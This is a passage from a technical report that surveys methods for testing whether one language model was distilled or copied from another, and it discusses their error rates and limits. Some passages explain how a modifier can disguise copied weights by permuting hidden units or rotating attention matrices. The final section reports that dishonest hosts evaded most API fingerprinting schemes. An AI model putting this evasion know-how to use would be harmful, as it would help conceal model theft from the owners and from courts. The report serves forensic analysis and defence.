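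*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models (2025)* proposes a test for distillation that uses the student's weights and doesn't need the teacher's weights or the training data. Rawat and colleagues group it with work on image models, so it may not work for language models.

### Watermarked outputs

A developer can prepare for a dispute by watermarking its model's text. The model uses a secret key when it chooses between plausible next tokens, which leaves a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. Another model trained on the text can pick up a faint version of the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar et al., 2026), a study from Meta, reports that Claude models released from August 2026 watermark their text.

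Chang and colleagues test for the pattern without access to the student's weights. They collect its answers and calculate how a small, fixed model would have to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same for teacher text marked with the real key, and for teacher text marked with many decoy keys. After removing the changes that unmarked models have in common, they check which key's text produces the change most similar to the suspect's. The evidence is

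p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

A suspect model that matches the real key better than all 999 decoys gets p = 0.001. A model unrelated to the key would do this by chance once in 1,000 tests.

At that false-positive rate, the method detected 79% of 1,200 distilled students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Detection still worked after quantisation, pruning and further reinforcement learning, but further training on unmarked text can weaken it. The teacher was an open model with 14 billion parameters and the students were smaller, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on the much larger models in the current disputes.

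Only someone with the key can run the test, and it doesn't work for text that a developer collected before the watermark existed. Anthropic's February allegations therefore still depend on its logs.

### Model outputs in ordinary web text

People post chatbots' answers on websites, in code and in public datasets, and other developers collect them with the rest of their training data. A model that calls itself Claude, or writes like it, may have learned to do so from web pages without its developer knowing where the text came from.

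A watermark match also doesn't show how a developer obtained the teacher's text. The 0.1% false-positive rate in Chang and colleagues' study limits chance matches, but a student could also match the key because it learned from enough watermarked text on public websites. The match would then correctly indicate that the student had trained on the teacher's text, but a lawyer would be wrong to conclude from it that the developer had opened fraudulent accounts.

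Comparing a suspect model with its earlier version should cancel out the effect of some of the web text they share, but not of text that appeared between the two training runs. This limitation can seriously weaken the comparison, as Rawat and colleagues' attempt to find the teacher of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, shows. They had no close relative to compare it with, so they used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. The best matches were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. On its own, that result would suggest that OpenAI had distilled its Chinese competitors' models, but the same method also ranked OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top as possible teachers of R1, so all of these models may share an influence from o1.

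A second clue in the same direction was the use of unusual typographical characters, which is more common in OpenAI's o1 and o3 than in other models. Both R1 and GPT-OSS favored these characters. So did all four student models that the researchers had distilled from o1, but three of the nine models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 also showed a weaker preference. The researchers call these findings preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

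When a training dataset is public, identifying the teacher model also doesn't show that anyone broke a contract. Researchers trained s1.1-32B, one of the seven real models in the study, on datasets that R1 had generated. Any firm could download such a dataset and do the same without opening an account with DeepSeek. The test could correctly identify R1 as the teacher, but the firm would not have accepted DeepSeek's terms of service, and R1's MIT-style licence would not restrict the firm's use of the outputs.

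## Technical tests for whether one model derives from another

Unlike the student in Case C, the models in Cases A, B and D reuse the base model's weights, which usually leaves more direct traces. The tests below compare a suspect model with a particular base model to find those traces.

The tests a tester can run depend on access to the suspect model. If its weights are public, the tester can compare them with the base model's and also examine the model's internal calculations. An API returns only answers, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The tester normally has full access to the base model, because the base model's owner is usually the one who suspects copying.

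### Comparing the weights

The obvious test is to calculate the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, which is 1 if the weights are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. This test works well after light fine-tuning but can fail after much more training. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) cites a similarity of 0.998 between Llama-2-7B and a version fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, but only 0.01 for CodeLlama-7B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens.

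A modifier can also make the weights look completely different without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, and its output is

y = v1 × f(w1 × x) + v2 × f(w2 × x)

If the modifier swaps w1 with w2 and v1 with v2, the weights change position in the file, but the sum stays the same. A layer with ten units has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and the layers of large models have thousands of units.

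Attention layers, which work out how strongly each token should draw on the others, allow a more thorough disguise. They multiply the tokens' activations by two matrices, W_Q and W_K, and the resulting attention scores depend only on the product W_Q W_Kᵀ (the ᵀ means that rows and columns change places). A modifier can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C, such as a rotation, and cancel the effect in W_K:

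(W_Q C)(W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q C C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

The simplest example is to double every number in W_Q and halve every number in W_K.

SELF avoids both problems by using quantities that these changes cannot affect, called invariants. For each layer, the tester calculates two matrices:

X1 = W_Q W_Kᵀ

X2 = W_Qᵀ W_K

The tester takes the singular values of X1, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. C cancels out of X1, and reordering rows or columns does not change singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1 even after its rows are swapped.

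The tester computes the eigenvalues of X2, which are the factors by which the matrix scales the vectors whose direction it preserves. The reordering cancels out in X2, and C changes the matrix only in a way that keeps its eigenvalues the same.

The fingerprint consists of the 256 largest values of each type from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in all. The tester scales each list to the same length, adds up the absolute differences between the two models' fingerprints, and counts a total below 24 as a match. When Zhang, Xu and Zheng randomly reordered the dimensions of a small model, OPT-1.3B, the absolute changes in its query weights added up to nearly 2.7 million, while the fingerprint changed by 0.005.

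| Suspect model | Base model | Modification | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 4-bit | Llama-2-7B | Quantisation | 0.02 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuning | 0.8 |
| EvoLLM-jp-7B | Each of three parents | Merging | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Training on another model's outputs | 4.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Llama-2-7B | Training on 500 billion more tokens | 12.7 |
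| Sheared-Llama-1.3B, before retraining | Llama-2-7B | Pruning | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Llama-2-7B | None, unrelated | 34.5 |

The DeepSeek model was distilled from R1, but it started from Llama's weights. The test detects those weights and gives no information about the teacher model. The heavily pruned model barely counts as a match, so further changes to a model pruned that heavily could keep the test from detecting a match.

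On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven base models, SELF detected 97.9% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the threshold at 24, it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly. This slightly overstates its accuracy because the researchers chose 24 partly for its results on the same benchmark, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99%. The main failure was a merged model with a very small share of TinyLlama's weights, so this test can miss a merge that creates licence obligations.

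### Calculating the probability of a chance match

SELF's threshold depends on which unrelated models the researchers tested. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models had started training from separate random weights.

Their test uses the fact that hidden units have no natural order. If two developers train models separately, there is no reason for unit 1 in one model to resemble unit 1 in the other more than it resembles unit 700. Fine-tuning changes the units but leaves them in their places. The test has four steps:

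1. Take the same layer from both models, as a matrix with one row for each hidden unit.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other.
3. Pair up the rows so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, and convert the result into a p-value.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation:

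r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference in position between the two units in a pair. Suppose the layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 respectively. The squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orderings, five give 0.9 or more, so chance would produce such a result about 4% of the time. If 20 units all paired with their counterparts, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 2.4 × 10^18. With thousands of units, p-values for derived models can be extremely small.

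If the two models started from separate random weights, a p-value below 0.001 occurs once in 1,000 tests, whatever data the developers used. This false-positive rate is guaranteed only if the base model's training treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. No such condition applies to the suspect model, so the base model's owner can rely on a low p-value without trusting the other developer. A high p-value is much weaker evidence of independence, because someone who modified a copy of the base model may have shuffled its hidden units.

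Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and obtained extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, or 37.5% of the original training budget. That is more than the EU's one-third criterion and close to the 40% in Case B. A modifier can therefore train a model enough to become its provider and still leave clear evidence of where the weights came from.

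The test is symmetrical, so it cannot show which model came first. If two firms separately fine-tuned the same base model, the test would also give a low p-value, although neither firm had copied the other. An investigator would need release dates or training records to tell these situations apart. The student in Case C counts as independent.

Zhu and colleagues propose a second test for models with shuffled units or different architectures. It aligns the hidden units by comparing their activations, then measures how similar the aligned models are. The result behaves like a p-value but lacks the mathematical guarantee. Across 141 independent pairs, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For every related pair, the result was almost zero, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch.

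This second test can also compare individual parts of two models. The researchers used it to match each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 models to the Llama 3.1-8B layers from which Meta made it. That could help in a dispute where a firm admits copying some layers but not others.

### Comparing activations

A tester who can run the suspect model and read its activations can compare how the two models process the same prompts. This avoids matching individual weights, which is difficult after pruning or a change of architecture.

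Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common way to do it. The tester runs n prompts through both models and records the activations at one layer, with one row per prompt, in a matrix X for the base model and Y for the suspect. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the similarity between every pair of prompts within each model. CKA measures whether the pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other:

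CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

HSIC(K, L) = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

HSIC stands for the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, H is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If each model produced a single number per prompt, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers. Reordering or rotating the columns of X leaves K unchanged, so the tester does not have to match the dimensions of one model to those of the other. The two models can also have different numbers of dimensions.

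REEF, a fingerprint built on CKA, uses 200 prompts and treats a score of 0.5 or more as a sign of derivation. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust high scores.

The first is a statistical bias. CKA was 0.976 when random numbers replaced the activations, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. Random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so each sample resembles only itself. The diagonal entries of both K and L are then much larger than the rest, which makes the two matrices look alike. A corrected formula lowered the score to 0.001.

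The other problem, that separately trained models can look alike, remains after the correction. Tang and colleagues compared seven such models and found corrected similarity scores of 0.61 to 0.80. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training seems to make models more alike, perhaps because developers use similar data for similar tasks. Qwen3-1.7B scored slightly higher with an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7B, than with its own instruction-tuned version.

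In Tang and colleagues' comparison of fingerprinting methods, REEF found all 98 related pairs but also reported all 672 unrelated pairs as related. This is a rival's assessment, and other researchers' results are less extreme. Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models and got REEF scores of only 0.19 to 0.24 on TruthfulQA, a question set that Tang and colleagues also used. The two groups tested different models, which may explain the gap. But on another set of prompts, Zhang, Xu and Zheng's scores for unrelated models rose to as much as 0.68. A fixed threshold is hard to defend when the score depends this much on the prompts.

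Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, follows the activations from layer to layer, a path they call the model's computational trajectory. For each prompt and layer, the tester records three numbers:

- how much the layer changes the activations, relative to their size before the change;
- how much this relative change differs from that of the previous layer;
- how far the activations have moved since the start of the network.

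If a layer receives a vector of length 10 and changes it by a vector of length 2, the first number is 0.2. If the next layer's first number is 0.3, its second number is 0.1. All three numbers depend only on lengths, so reordering the dimensions has no effect. The tester then subtracts the average over all prompts at each layer, rescales the results and calculates their cosine similarity with the base model's results. If the models have different numbers of layers, the tester compares layers at the same relative depth.

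TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly with the same threshold of 0.5. The pairs came from seven families of eight models each, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. Related pairs had an average similarity of 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248. The same 56 models recur across the pairs, so the false-positive rate is less certain than the number of pairs suggests.

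The same comparison included two older methods that examine weights. They detected 91.7% and 93.9% of the related pairs and flagged no unrelated pairs. Those results are better than REEF's for an owner who would rather miss a copy than accuse an innocent firm.

### Refusal vectors

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the internal traces of this training as a fingerprint. The tester runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model. At each layer, the refusal vector is the difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1:

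refusal vector = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

The tester averages the vectors from the middle layers and calculates the cosine similarity with the base model's vector.

| Modification | Similarity to the base model |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67 to 0.79 |

These figures come from seven base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Eight independently trained models had average similarities below 0.01 in absolute value. In another experiment, the method matched all 76 derived models to the correct base family out of six.

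In that experiment, every suspect model belonged to one of the candidate families. For suspects that may belong to none of them, Xu and Sheng propose reporting a match only above a threshold such as 0.2. That threshold would have rejected all the unrelated models they tried, but they chose it after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

Pruning weakened the fingerprint considerably. A pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B had similarities of only 0.29 to 0.34 with five other models derived from Llama. A distilled version scored 0.53 to 0.63 with the four that were not pruned. The distilled version appears to be the same DeepSeek model whose weights SELF found to be close to Llama's, so Xu and Sheng's explanation that distillation transfers knowledge without preserving the original parameters seems wrong here. Retraining probably changed how the model handles harmful requests but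 left its attention weights largely intact.

Unlike CKA, this method compares the dimensions one by one, so the two models must have the same number of dimensions in the same order. It is also unlikely to help with a base model that has had no refusal training.

### Counting matching answers

If the suspect is available only through an API, the tester has to rely on its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same short random prompts to both models and count how often the next token is the same:

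agreement = number of prompts with the same next token / number of prompts

They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to", because nearly all models would agree on those.

Unrelated models agree some of the time, so no level of agreement proves derivation by itself. The tester therefore also measures the suspect model's agreement with several control models known to be unrelated to it. The base model counts as the parent only if its agreement with the suspect model is significantly higher than that of every control.

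Suppose, for illustration, that the suspect agrees with the base model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with three controls on 450, 480 and 510. The base model has to beat the best control, so the difference that matters is 62% − 51% = 11 percentage points. In a simple test of two proportions, the standard error is

√(0.565 × 0.435 × 2 / 1,000) = 0.022

where 0.565 is the average of the two rates. The difference is about five standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in a million tests. With only 100 prompts and the same percentages, it would be 1.6 standard errors, and chance would produce it about 6% of the time.

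This probability differs in meaning from the one Zhu and colleagues calculate. It shows that the suspect resembles the base model more than it resembles the controls, but not why. If the suspect's developer had trained from scratch on much the same data as the base model's developer, and the controls came from developers with very different data, the result could be highly significant even though the accusation was false. Using more prompts would only make the result more significant. Good controls matter more than extra prompts, and they should include models as similar to the base model as an independent developer could plausibly make.

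Nikolić and colleagues ran their test on two benchmarks with more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion parameters. It identified 80 to 90% of the derived models, but 5 to 10% of the matches it reported were wrong. That error rate is acceptable for deciding what to investigate but too high for a lawsuit.

### Designing the prompts

Random prompts waste many queries because most of them produce answers that unrelated models share. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, a method that searches for prompts that bring out arbitrary preferences of the base model. It starts with a pair of words and an instruction to output a random word. It then adds a string of tokens after the instruction and keeps changing the string until the base model is slightly more likely to output the first word than the second, and much more likely to output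 either of them than anything else.

The slight preference makes the fingerprint distinctive because another developer's model would share it only by chance. Keeping other words unlikely makes the fingerprint more robust, since a small change to the model is then less likely to make it output a third word.

The standard fingerprint has 300 such prompts. If the API reveals probabilities, the tester can read the suspect's preference directly. Otherwise, the tester sends each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries, and counts which word comes up more often. The score is the percentage of the 300 preferences that the suspect shares with the base model, and the threshold comes from models known to be unrelated. If those models agreed on 52% of the preferences on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, a threshold three standard deviations higher would be 64%.

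Hu and colleagues tested five base models on 463 models with further training and 230 quantised ones.

| Access to the suspect | Further training: detected | Quantised: detected | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 90.3% to 96.7% | 87.5% to 95.7% | 0.6% |
| Text only | 86.7% to 96.1% | 81.2% to 98.4% | 1.5% |

The test missed some models that had been trained further, and these had often become much worse at general tasks. The missed versions of Mistral, for example, had lost about a fifth of their benchmark scores. An owner may care less about such copies, but the licence applies equally to fine-tunes that perform badly.

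### Comparing wrong answers

*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions. All the questions to which a model gives the same answer form a "decision region", and a derived model should inherit much of the layout of its parent's regions.

Correct answers are poor evidence that one model derives from another, because good models share them. Stemma starts with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and keeps 40 for which the base model gives the same wrong answer in whatever order the options appear, and ranks that answer above the alternatives by a wide margin. An unrelated model should rarely choose that answer. The tester then asks the suspect model each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and calculates the share of the 160 answers that match the base model's.

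Selecting the questions makes a large difference. In one example with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, its instruction-tuned version agreed with it on 32 of 40 randomly chosen questions, and an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 21. On the 40 selected questions, the instruction-tuned version agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, which is what random guessing among four options would give.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested the method on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, drawn from 56 models. The related models included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions, and some of the unrelated ones had similar architectures and training recipes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Stemma detected 86 of the related pairs (87.8%) and wrongly flagged about 7 of the unrelated pairs.

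Stemma still detected 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate when the suspect models ran under changed conditions, such as added instructions, retrieved documents or a request to reason step by step. This matters for commercial services, where an outsider does not control these settings.

Other methods did much worse in their comparison. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4% of the related pairs and LLMPrint detected 7.1%. Much of the difference seems to come from formatting. Chat services wrap each prompt in a template that marks it as a user's message, whereas the fingerprints of the original pretrained models used plain text. When the researchers used plain text for both models, Nikolić and colleagues' test ranked pairs slightly better overall than Stemma, but Stemma still detected the most related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate.

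LLMPrint's detection rate was 81 to 98% in its developers' tests but 7.1% in a rival team's, a gap too large to be due to chance. The rival team had less reason to tune LLMPrint carefully, and it used different models and settings. Until somebody with no method of their own runs all of these tests on the same models, the published detection rates are best treated as what each test can achieve under favourable conditions.

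Sometimes an investigator can't choose the prompts and has only a record of ordinary conversations. For such cases, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, built a classifier that picks the most likely source from 100 known models. A separate language model reads each prompt and answer, and the classifier uses that model's activations to make its choice. It was right 50.4% of the time from one answer and 96.2% from 100 answers. With 100 answers, it only confused models from the same family. READER identifies which listed model produced the text, so it could expose a service that secretly runs somebody else's model, but it does not test whether a new model derives from one on the list.

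### Planting a mark before release

The methods above all use properties that the base model already has. A developer can also plant a watermark in the model, usually a set of secret prompts that trigger unusual responses. A modifier who copies the weights also copies the watermark, without knowing it is there.

The owner has to add the watermark before releasing the model, and should release only the marked version, because the watermark doesn't protect copies that are already public. The owner writes the triggers, chooses a response to each and fine-tunes the model on these pairs, along with ordinary examples so that the model otherwise behaves normally. The owner then has to check that the triggers work, that ordinary prompts don't set off the responses, and that the model has not become noticeably worse.

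The owner should also choose the responses at random and leave a dated record of them with an independent party. Otherwise an accused firm could argue that the owner had searched for odd answers the two models happened to share and called them a watermark afterwards.

To test a suspect model, the owner sends the triggers and counts how many produce their secret responses. Suppose there are ten triggers, and the owner picked each response at random from 1,000 words. An unrelated model that answered with random words from the same list would match three or more about once in 8 million tests. Three matches would be strong evidence of derivation even if the other seven triggers no longer worked.

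Further training can remove a planted mark. Xu and Sheng compared their refusal-vector method with two kinds of planted mark, Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash, on 48 derived models. The marks' triggers produced the secret answers in 52.1% and 58.3% of cases, respectively. Refusal vectors identified the right base family every time, but they require access to the suspect model's activations, while triggers work through an API. The two tasks also differ, since picking the best of six families is easier than producing one exact answer.

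Owners can also mark a model by editing particular facts in it, or by making it add a statistical watermark only when it writes about a chosen subject. Hu and colleagues, who list these methods, point out that any such change can make the model less useful and comes too late for models already released.

### Access, modifications and meaning of a match

The table covers each test in cases where the person modifying the model isn't trying to defeat that test. It includes reordering only where the researchers checked for it or designed the test to withstand it.

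| Test | Access to the suspect | Modifications survived in published tests | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values and eigenvalues (SELF) | Weights | Fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning, most merging, reordering | Shared weights |
| Independence test with exact p-values | Weights, same architecture | Fine-tuning, including 750 billion more tokens | Shared weights |
| Independence test with aligned units | Weights | Fine-tuning, pruning, changed architecture, retrained layers, reordering | Shared weights, and in which layers |
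| CKA (REEF) | Activations | Fine-tuning, pruning, merging, reordering | Similar internal behaviour, which unrelated models often share |
| Computational trajectories (TrFP) | Activations | Fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning, merging, reordering | Similar internal behaviour |
| Refusal vectors | Activations | Fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation, merging; much weaker after pruning | Similar internal behaviour on harmful prompts |
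| Agreement on random prompts | Text answers | Fine-tuning; much weaker when prompt formats differ | Similar behaviour |
| Optimised prompts (LLMPrint) | Text answers, preferably with probabilities | Further training, quantisation; far weaker in a rival's test | Similar behaviour |
| Wrong answers to selected questions (Stemma) | Text answers | Fine-tuning, adapters, quantisation, merging, distillation, changed settings | Similar behaviour |
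| Secret triggers | Text answers, and a mark planted before release | About half of the derived models in one comparison | A planted mark |

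## How often the tests err, and how they can be defeated or faked

A provenance test can wrongly report a match, which harms the accused developer, or miss a derived model, which harms the original model's owner. Published studies usually give a rate for each error, but neither rate is the probability that a particular accusation is true.

### From error rates to the chance that a match is right

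Suppose a test detects 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. An owner runs it on 10,000 suspects, of which 100 derive from the owner's model. The test finds 95 of those, but also flags 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models. Only 95 of its 194 matches are right, or 49%. In general,

share of matches that are right = (d × r) / (d × r + f × (1 − r))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and r is the share of suspects that are derived.

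| Share of suspects that are derived | Matches that are right, at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |

An owner who tests thousands of randomly chosen models probably falls near the top of the table, and one with a separate reason for suspicion, such as the references to Kimi that users found in Cursor's product, falls nearer the bottom.

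Benchmarks can make matches look more reliable than they would be in use. Stemma tests whether models are related by comparing their wrong answers. In its main test, 98 of the 770 pairs were related, and about 92% of the reported matches were right. If only 1 suspect in 100 were derived, 47% of its matches would be right at the same error rates. Zhang, Safronov and Martin, who developed Stemma, warn against using its scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

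The false-positive rate is also only an estimate. If a test gives no false matches in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The eight unrelated models in Xu and Sheng's check of refusal vectors make only 28 pairs, so even if the pairs were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent pairs with no false matches. The near-zero similarities between the eight models are stronger evidence than the absence of false matches alone, but eight models can't represent everything a developer might build.

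The value of a negative result to the owner depends on the test's detection rate. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a suspect model is derived from theirs. If a test with a 95% detection rate finds no match, that chance falls to about 5%. In the Stemma comparison, Nikolić and colleagues' test detected 19.4% of related pairs. At that rate, a negative result lowers the chance only to 45%.

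### Innocent reasons for a match

To rule out an innocent explanation, the tester needs control models that share whatever feature might explain the match.

| Innocent explanation | Tests it can mislead | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and training recipe | Activations and answers | Independently trained models of the same design and similar size |
| Much the same training data | Activations and answers | Models trained from scratch on similar data |
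| Text from the same teacher model | Mainly answers | Models from other families that learned from that teacher |
| Shared ancestor | All, including tests of weights | The ancestor and other fine-tunes of it |

Shared data can make independently trained models score higher than copies on a test for copying. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined a test for image classifiers that looks for signs of the owner's training data. On one common dataset, the highest score for an independently trained model was 90%, while the lowest for a model derived from the owner's was 73%, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

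Zhu and colleagues' exact test of weights avoids the first three problems but not the fourth. If the accuser's model is a fine-tune of a public model, the accuser has to show that the suspect model is closer to the accuser's version than to the public model or to other people's fine-tunes of it.

Stemma's benchmark groups each pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version and six other variants, and counts any match within a group as correct. If a firm fine-tuned the pretrained model and never used the instruction-tuned version, a match between the firm's model and the instruction-tuned version would still count as correct. Stemma's detection rate therefore doesn't measure how often the test identifies the specific model that another was derived from.

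Suitable controls may not exist. If a developer trained a closed model on private data, there may be no independent model trained on similar data. A tester can then report that the suspect model is unusually similar to the base model, but cannot rule out similar training data as the reason.

### Comparing one suspect with many candidates

Suppose a tester doesn't know where a suspect came from and compares it with 200 unrelated candidates. If each comparison has a 1% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false match is

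1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

The tester should expect two false matches on average. The errors are probably not independent, because a suspect that resembles one Qwen model is likely to resemble others. False matches therefore tend to cluster, which makes it less likely that any occur but leaves the average at two. The risk of a false match also rises when an accuser tries several tests or sets of prompts and reports only the best result. Five independent attempts, each with a 1% false-match rate, produce at least one false match about 5% of the time.

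The usual correction is to divide the acceptable error by the number of comparisons. To keep the overall probability of a false match below 5%, each of the 200 comparisons would need a false-positive rate of 0.025%. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 12,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches, and Stemma's benchmark had 672. Exact p-values computed from model weights can easily be small enough, but the tester needs the suspect model's weights to compute them.

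### The Model Provenance Set

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose testing all the candidates together. Their method has four steps:

1. Send the same prompts to the suspect and every candidate. For each prompt, record a distance of 0 if a candidate gives the same next token as the suspect, and 1 if it doesn't. (A second version compares meanings instead.)
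2. For each candidate, calculate t = (its average distance − the average for all candidates) / standard error.
3. Take the candidate with the lowest t. Shuffle the distances among the candidates, separately for each prompt, and recalculate the lowest t. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as low as the real one.
4. If the p-value is no higher than a chosen level, such as 5%, move the candidate into the provenance set and repeat the test on the rest. Otherwise, stop.

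Suppose 19 of 20 candidates disagree with the suspect on 55% of prompts and the last disagrees on 40%. The average is 54.25%, so the last candidate is 14.25 percentage points closer to the suspect than average. Shuffling spreads its low distances across all 20 candidates, so a gap that large almost never appears by chance. The method puts this candidate in the set and then finds nothing unusual among the other 19.

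The set can be empty, or it can contain several models, which suits merges and chains of fine-tunes. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 455 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average.

They also found that methods which test each candidate separately did worse as the number of candidates grew. They report that with 50 candidates, the recall of REEF, the activation test, fell to around 0.1 because it flagged so many clean models as derived. But they define recall as the share of derived models detected, which false alarms cannot reduce, so the 0.1 is probably the share of clean models that REEF correctly cleared.

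#### What the guarantee assumes

The main guarantee is that, at a level of 5%, the set should contain every true ancestor among the candidates with a probability of at least 95% as the number of prompts grows without limit. In the experiments, results levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts. The proof defines the true ancestors as the candidates with the smallest expected distance from the suspect, so it assumes that no unrelated model is closer and that all ancestors are equally close. The second assumption doesn't fit a chain of fine-tunes, because Qiu and colleagues themselves find that a model resembles its parent more than its grandparent.

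An accused developer cares more about false matches. The method keeps their rate at or below the chosen level only if all unrelated candidates have the same expected distance from the suspect. Real models differ in architecture and data, so some unrelated candidate will normally be closer than average. With 100,000 prompts, the standard error is at most about 0.16 percentage points, so a candidate just one point closer than average is at least about six standard errors away. Using more prompts therefore improves detection of true ancestors but also makes the method more likely to falsely match an unrelated model that happens to be similar.

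Under a second theorem, the method will find exactly the right set if it uses enough prompts and every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate by some minimum gap. Similar training data could remove that gap. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the set may include extra models when unrelated candidates come from the true parent's family.

#### Claims of non-infringement

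A developer could also use the method to defend itself. Qiu and colleagues call the p-value from the first round, with all candidates included, the Non-Infringement Score. A high score means no candidate stands out as unusually close to the accused model. In their experiments, the score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor among the candidates and near zero for models with one or two.

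The gap between those averages is large, but the score is not the probability that a model was developed independently. It covers only the listed candidates, so a derived model could score high if its real base model is left off the list. Using too few prompts could also produce a high score.

According to the paper's proof, p-values for clean models should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The average here is above 0.85, so the score doesn't behave as the theory predicts, and a court or regulator couldn't read it as an ordinary p-value. Other researchers should reproduce the result before a developer relies on it in a dispute.

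### When the suspect's developer tries to avoid detection

Most published detection rates come from tests on models whose developers weren't trying to defeat the test. Zhang, Safronov and Martin expressly exclude firms that adapt a model or its service to evade Stemma. They concede that a single public set of questions makes evasion easier, and suggest mixing several sets or writing private questions.

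*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes that work through an API against a dishonest host. The host has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret choices and has no other model of the same quality. The evasion rate is the share of the owner's test queries that no longer identify the model.

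The best evasion rate was 100% for eight schemes, 94% for the ninth and 65% for the tenth. In most cases the model kept at least 90% of its performance on tests of mathematics, science, factual knowledge and following instructions. The experiments used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some rates depended on how strictly the owner checked the answers. A more lenient check reduced the rate for Chain & Hash from 100% to 95%.

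The eight schemes include both kinds of planted mark that Xu and Sheng compared with refusal vectors. In that comparison, the triggers still worked in more than half of cases after ordinary modifications. They almost never worked against a host that tried to evade them.

The tenth scheme, a statistical watermark on answers about a chosen subject, held up better than its 65% evasion rate suggests. After evasion, the mark was still detectable in about 35 of 100 answers, compared with about 1 in 100 for an unmarked model. If the answers are independent, an owner who collects 100 of them still has very strong evidence. Nasery and colleagues consider this kind of scheme promising.

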